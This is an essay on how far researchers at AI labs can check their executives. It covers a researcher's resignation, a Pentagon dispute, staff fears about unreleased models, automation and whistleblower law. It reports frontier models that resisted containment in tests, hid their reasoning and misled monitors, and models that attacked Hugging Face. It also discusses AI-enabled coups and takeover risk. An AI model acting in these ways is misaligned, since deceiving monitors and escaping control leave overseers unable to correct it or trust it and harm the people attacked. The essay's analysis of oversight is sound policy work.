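*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

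His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two senior colleagues then publicly supported him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

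Coxon could not bargain by threatening to leave, because he had already left. Anthropic lost one researcher, and he did not join a rival. But he had people's attention, and they had a reason to believe him. Sceptics suspect AI companies of warning about their products' power as a way of advertising it, and someone who gives up a well-paid career is harder to suspect of that.

Hubinger and Marks voiced their concerns from inside Anthropic instead of resigning. They kept their access to the company's models and their influence over its research, but they could not show the same sacrifice as someone who had left. Hubinger supported Coxon's account of the danger but did not accept his verdict on the company. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

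The resignation affected politics sooner than it affected the laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI safeguards, said within a day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon had urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and people inside Anthropic mostly responded with endorsements, perhaps because Amodei, their chief executive, was already saying something similar. Later in September, Hubinger quoted an essay by Amodei when he warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

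### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Researchers have also influenced dealings with the government. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics noted that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

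Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran when the department was giving it up, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's later attempt to settle with the Pentagon. Little is public about how they did so, and it is unclear whether they had any part in the original refusal. The company's leaders may have refused without needing to be persuaded.

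OpenAI's deal shows a weakness in this sort of influence. Anthropic's researchers might want to limit the military's use of AI, and their employer might agree to hold out, but they would achieve little if the Pentagon could buy a similar model elsewhere the same day. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tried to overcome this by signing joint letters at important moments in the companies' relations with the government. A joint letter could work if staff at every plausible supplier joined in, but a single capable company with a more willing workforce would defeat it.

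### Models that staff think too unsafe to release

The widest disagreement became public on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

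Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI. People who talk to reporters are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that none of the employees is named. But the companies did not deny a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training on a recent model to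 improve security.

Anthropic also replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair answer to part of the staff's case. Researchers can more easily win an argument against releasing a model than one against using it, because the company keeps the benefits of an unreleased model for itself. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2 but was already using it heavily for coding, AI agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the staff only prevented releases, the strongest models would still help build their successors, and fewer outsiders could examine them.

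### Where the leverage stops

A difficulty with most of these cases is that executives and researchers were often moving in the same direction. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and adopted new safety practices. Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had started a broader shift in thinking across the industry (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The attack probably also gave the researchers more leverage, because it was an example of the danger that executives could not dismiss as speculation.

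On the evidence so far, researchers have not stopped anything that executives badly wanted, which would be a harder test of their influence. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, a month after its chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The researchers' influence is clearest in donations, positions on legislation and public statements, which are much smaller concessions for a company than giving up its next model.

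OpenAI also fired three safety researchers on 1 October, and whatever its reasons, their colleagues learned that campaigning for safety did not protect them. Scarcity protects some researchers more than others. Losing an engineer who knows how to make a large training run succeed can delay a product. A safety researcher may be just as skilled, but the company can still launch on time without them.

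Officials in Washington have also complained that the companies are inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the voluntary safety agreement it had recently signed with President Trump.

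The complaint is partly right, though "neutered" exaggerates. A government that makes a deal with a chief executive wants to know that the company will carry it out, and Curi suggests that such a deal now has to satisfy the top scientists too. But a divided company can also bargain harder. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator gains when he can show that he is unable to concede. A chief executive who can truthfully say that his best researchers would resign over a contract may get better terms, unless the other side can go to a competitor.

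### Whether automation will remove the leverage

All this influence depends on executives needing researchers, but the researchers are building systems that may do their jobs. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more generally that people who seized political power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a small group may be able to do without those people. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to the leaders of one institution, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones.

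The same reasoning applies to a company, with lower stakes. Leaders give way to researchers they cannot replace. If AI could do the research, including the parts that only a few people now understand, a mass resignation would do less damage. If the AI also obeyed whoever controlled the company, leaders could use it to carry out decisions that their staff would refuse to carry out. Only a regulator, court or investor could then stop them.

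AI already does part of the work, as Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 for coding shows. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. But in October Curi reported that the companies still needed highly specialised researchers to build better models, so those researchers had not yet lost their leverage.

If AI could do half the steps in a company's research, the researchers would not necessarily have lost half their leverage. How much they lost would depend on how the steps fit together. Suppose that a company's research is worth $10 billion a year, and that its leader wants to take a decision worth $4 billion to him. Every researcher would resign over it, and only AI can replace them. Let p be the share of steps that AI can complete unaided. If each step is useful by itself, the loss from the resignations in billions of dollars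 is:

10 × (1 − p)

If research instead comes in projects of ten steps, and a project is worthless unless all ten succeed, the loss is:

10 × (1 − p¹⁰)

| Steps AI completes unaided | Loss if each step is useful by itself | Loss if a project needs all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 70% | $3.0 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 90% | $1.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 97% | $0.3 billion | $2.6 billion |

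The leader can ignore the threat once the loss falls below $4 billion. That happens when AI can do 60 per cent of the steps in the first case, but only at about 95 per cent in the second. The numbers are invented. Real research lies between the two cases, because an AI agent that fails at a step can often try again. But the second case shows how researchers could keep nearly all their leverage through most of automation and then lose it quickly.

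Partial automation could weaken researchers as a faction while making some individuals more powerful, because fewer people may remain essential. If only twenty researchers can do the steps that AI cannot, each has more bargaining power than before, but a leader can pay twenty people to stay, or choose them for their loyalty, much more easily than win over a thousand.

Leaving may become harder for researchers even sooner. If the best models stay inside the companies that built them, a researcher who resigns loses access to the tools that made her productive. A rival would have to match both those tools and her pay, and she would find both hard to provide if she started her own company.

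Another objection is that the AI may not obey. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to do so, and cannot easily use people to control it. The same would be true of a chief executive who replaced his researchers with AI. They are the people best able to tell him whether the models are doing what he asked, and Mills's sources say that some models already conceal their reasoning. A prudent leader would therefore keep some people to check the AI, and they would have some of the leverage that the other researchers had lost. But the risk of disobedience would not stop a leader who was reckless, or who wrongly believed that his models were under control, from replacing them all.

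Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. The systems' refusals would then provide some of the protection that staff refusals provide now. But whoever controls the training at the company could remove these refusals, so other people would have to be able to inspect the training.

Some of the researchers' influence never depended on their being hard to replace. Coxon reached 100 million people after he had stopped working, and a researcher who sees a rushed safety test can tell a regulator about it even if an AI could do her job. Automation threatens this kind of influence more slowly, by reducing the number of people who can see what goes on.

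Researchers who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they still can. A legal duty to admit independent assessors, for example, would serve them better than a promise from the chief executive, because outsiders could enforce it after the researchers had gone. The chief executive could break a promise once he no longer needed them.

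## Whether insiders should be able to block their leaders

Researchers at AI companies can sometimes stop a decision because their employers need them. A veto would turn that influence into a right: a decision would fail if enough staff objected, whoever had made it. The simplest argument for one runs:

1. Insiders see dangers before anybody else does.
2. They will use a veto in the public interest.
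3. No outside body can act in time.
4. Therefore insiders should be able to block their leaders' decisions.

### What insiders see

People who train and test a model can read its reasoning, watch it fail and hear a colleague admit that a test was rushed. Governments depend on insiders like these in other industries. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) reports that nearly $53 billion, or about 70 per cent of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, came from whistleblowers' tips. But fraud whistleblowers can receive a share of the money, an incentive to speak that AI researchers lack.

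The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits the premise only in part, because insiders noticed the weakness first but the victim was the first to tell the public about the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing.

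Insiders also disagree about what they see. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers later dismissed, guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers. A group that size could not use a veto that required a majority, but if a veto required only a tenth of the staff, such a group could block almost anything, including safety measures that most of their colleagues wanted.

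### Whose interests a veto would serve

Some insiders have put the public's interest ahead of their own. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, has pledged to donate his shares (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). But these two are known because what they did was unusual, and a veto would also belong to their colleagues, most of whom have made no such sacrifice.

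Suppose an engineer holds $3 million of her employer's shares and expects a six-month delay to the next model to cut their price by 10 per cent. She would lose $300,000 if she helped to stop a dangerous release, and avoid the same loss if she helped to stop a new testing rule that would cause the same delay. Even if she is honest, she may find the arguments against the testing rule a little more convincing. Her shares also give her some reason to prevent a disaster, which would lower their price, but other people would suffer most of the harm, and she might have sold by then.

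Besides money, attachment to their work and friendship can also influence employees. An engineer who has spent two years on a model wants people to use it, and a researcher may sign a letter because her closest friends have signed. Across a company, these pressures probably favour launching, because most of a developer's staff build or sell its products, though in a safety team friendship might push a researcher towards stopping a release. The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023 had shares, jobs and friendships at stake, and nobody has managed to separate those motives from concern for the company's mission.

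Staff do sometimes oppose their leaders, as when OpenAI employees objected to Greg Brockman's political donation. They lost little by objecting, so this is weak evidence of how they would vote on a decision that might halve the value of their shares.

Even people who care only about the public can disagree about what it needs. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). An employee who believes this could in good conscience veto a rule that kept strong models from the public, and a colleague who thinks those models are dangerous could, also in good conscience, veto their release.

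Some invented numbers show how much the second premise has to carry. Leaders take 100 decisions, of which 10 are dangerous. The staff block 8 of those 10, but through error or self-interest they also block 18 of the 90 sound ones. If stopping a dangerous decision is worth H and stopping a sound one costs C, the veto does more good than harm when:

8H > 18C, or H > 2.25C

High stakes are not in themselves an argument for a veto, because they make the staff's mistakes more harmful whether they block a sound decision or let a bad one through. A supporter of the veto will answer that a disaster does far more than 2.25 times the harm of a lost launch. That would justify the veto if every sound decision were a launch, but some of the 18 sound decisions may be safety reforms, and blocking one of those can also lead to a disaster.

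### Whether anybody outside can act in time

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit, because events often move too fast to wait for governments. His view of governments is well supported. California, for example, took four months to sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a package of AI bills, called its progress "a frustratingly slow process".

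Yet in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal basis, that a legal technology firm sued, and that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The third premise is therefore not always true. The episode is also a warning that a government able to act that quickly can do so for bad reasons.

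How quickly an outside body can act depends partly on laws that the companies help write. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to halt a model's training, and only from one court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic would not want to give wide discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it, but he would at least let state attorneys general apply to the court too. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that limits the states. If something like the original draft became law, a developer would have helped make the third premise closer to true.

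Even if all three premises hold, they show only that insiders should be able to raise an alarm and get a fast response, not that insiders should make the final decision. Similarly, anybody in a building can set off the fire alarm, but the fire brigade decides when people may go back in.

### The same letter, sent twice

Suppose 700 of a developer's 1,000 employees sign a letter saying that they will resign on Friday unless the board reverses a decision. That decision might be to release a model that the company's own testers think could help attackers shut down power grids, or to hold back every model until independent testers approve it.

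Many people who worry about AI would applaud the first letter and condemn the second, although both have the same number of signatures and the same form of threat. The first letter's concern for safety isn't enough to justify treating them differently, because the second letter's signatories may believe that the testing rule would hand the lead to a less careful rival. A fair standard has to be one that both groups could have accepted before they knew which letter they would sign.

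| Standard | Letter against the release | Letter against the testing rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed financial stakes | Signatories with shares probably lose money if they win | Signatories with shares probably gain | People with a stake may still be right |
| Public reasons | The testers' findings, so far as they are safe to publish | Evidence that the rule would help a careless rival | A false argument can be well written |
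| Reversibility | The company can release the model later | The board can adopt the rule later, but a dangerous model may come out first | A string of short delays can become permanent |
| Outside review | A reviewer checks the danger | A reviewer checks the claim about rivals | Somebody has to choose the reviewer |

Disclosing signatories' financial interests helps outsiders decide how much weight to give a letter. A request from 700 people is better evidence if it would make them poorer than if it would make them richer. A financial interest should not disqualify anybody, because an engineer with $3 million in shares may also be the person who understands the fault.

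Both letters could meet the demand for public reasons, which people fail mainly by giving none. The demand also applies to leaders. OpenAI's directors would have failed it in 2023, when they publicly gave one vague sentence to explain why they had dismissed Altman.

Reversibility separates the two letters most clearly. Someone who thinks delaying AI causes deaths by delaying new medicines could object that this standard simply favours caution. The objection has some merit, but the standard does not always favour people who call themselves cautious. It would also count against a safety measure that nobody could undo, such as destroying the only copy of a model.

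Outside review does the most to settle a dispute between people who disagree about the risk. Under such a rule, each letter would lead only to a pause of perhaps 14 days, while someone with no shares or job in the company examined the claims. In the earlier example, suppose the reviewer upholds 7 of the 8 justified objections and rejects 15 of the 18 mistaken ones. The company then loses 3 sound decisions instead of 18, plus the time lost to the pauses, and still avoids most of the dangerous ones. The two sides would need to agree on the reviewer before a dispute began, because afterwards each would want someone sympathetic to its own position.

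### Accountability and its limits

Opponents of a veto can point out that directors and officials are accountable to other people. Directors have legal duties, and shareholders or an attorney general can sometimes take them to court. Voters can remove a government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Nobody elected the 700 signatories, and if they turn out to be wrong, they can move to another job within a month.

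The US Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection prevents this. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking bills on children's online safety, federal spending and fraud in this way. An objection protects the existing law whether or not the bill is any good. The Senate can still debate the bill and vote on it, so the rule is closer to a pause than to a true veto. Because the Senate has little time for such debates, though, an objection can still stop the bill from ever passing. If staff objections could pause a reform, the pause would need a deadline to keep it from becoming a veto in the same way.

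The reply is that accountable people often lack the knowledge or the will to decide well. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) found that rules meant to protect the Senate's data allow staff to use basic chatbots but not the more capable AI agents that the Senate is being asked to regulate. When the will is lacking, the cause is mostly competition. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The testers could have delayed the release if they had held a veto.

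Ignorance is easier to cure than unwillingness to act. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee now includes Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. If a committee with such a member allows a reckless release, nobody will be able to blame a lack of expertise. But telling the truth to people who have decided not to act changes nothing, which is a reason to let staff take their evidence to several outside bodies, so that one indifferent official cannot bury it.

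Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman when she was an OpenAI director, argued in November 2026 that safety should not rest on trusting any one person. That is an argument against an all-powerful chief executive, but it also raises a problem for a staff veto because seven hundred employees, though not one person, have the same employer and an interest in the same share price, and many of them have friends in common.

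### Protecting voice without granting a veto

A middle position between a veto and silence is to protect employees who report a danger but leave the decision to somebody else. California adopted a version of this in SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers the most capable AI models. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
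|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own safety and transparency rules | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; a breach of federal law; a security weakness |
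| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the same protection and the power to investigate or fix the problem | Most federal regulators and law enforcement agencies, Congress, or their own employer |
| Status | In force | Pending in Congress |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports every quarter to directors and senior officers, except anyone a report accuses.

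The rule on proof may matter most to a dismissed employee. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without such a rule, an employee can rarely show why she was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, since harm to children from a chatbot would not easily meet its definition of a catastrophe.

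The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 leave out many people. Late amendments removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that such changes weakened the law. The protections probably also exclude researchers who train models but aren't responsible for safety incidents, though an older California law still protects them if they report that their employer has broken the law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises SB 53 but credits it with giving staff a secure reporting channel and making employers tell them their rights.

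OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 shows the limits of this protection. All three worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees, and anything they told their superiors about a catastrophic risk would be protected. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. But the only reason OpenAI gave him, he said, was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. The law's list of people an employee may tell does not include METR, journalists or the public. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A court that applied SB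 53 would have to decide whether the researchers' internal warnings played any part in their dismissal.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack either. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, has called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

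The federal bill's lower threshold would suit such a case better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

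Neither measure requires anyone to stop a release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's rules, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Warnings may also be handled too late. A tester who uses the anonymous channel two weeks before a launch might get her first update after the model is out, and the directors might not see her report until the end of the quarter. A developer could fix this without waiting for Congress by sending directors every report about a coming release before they approve the release, and by letting an outside reviewer delay the launch for a fixed number of days.
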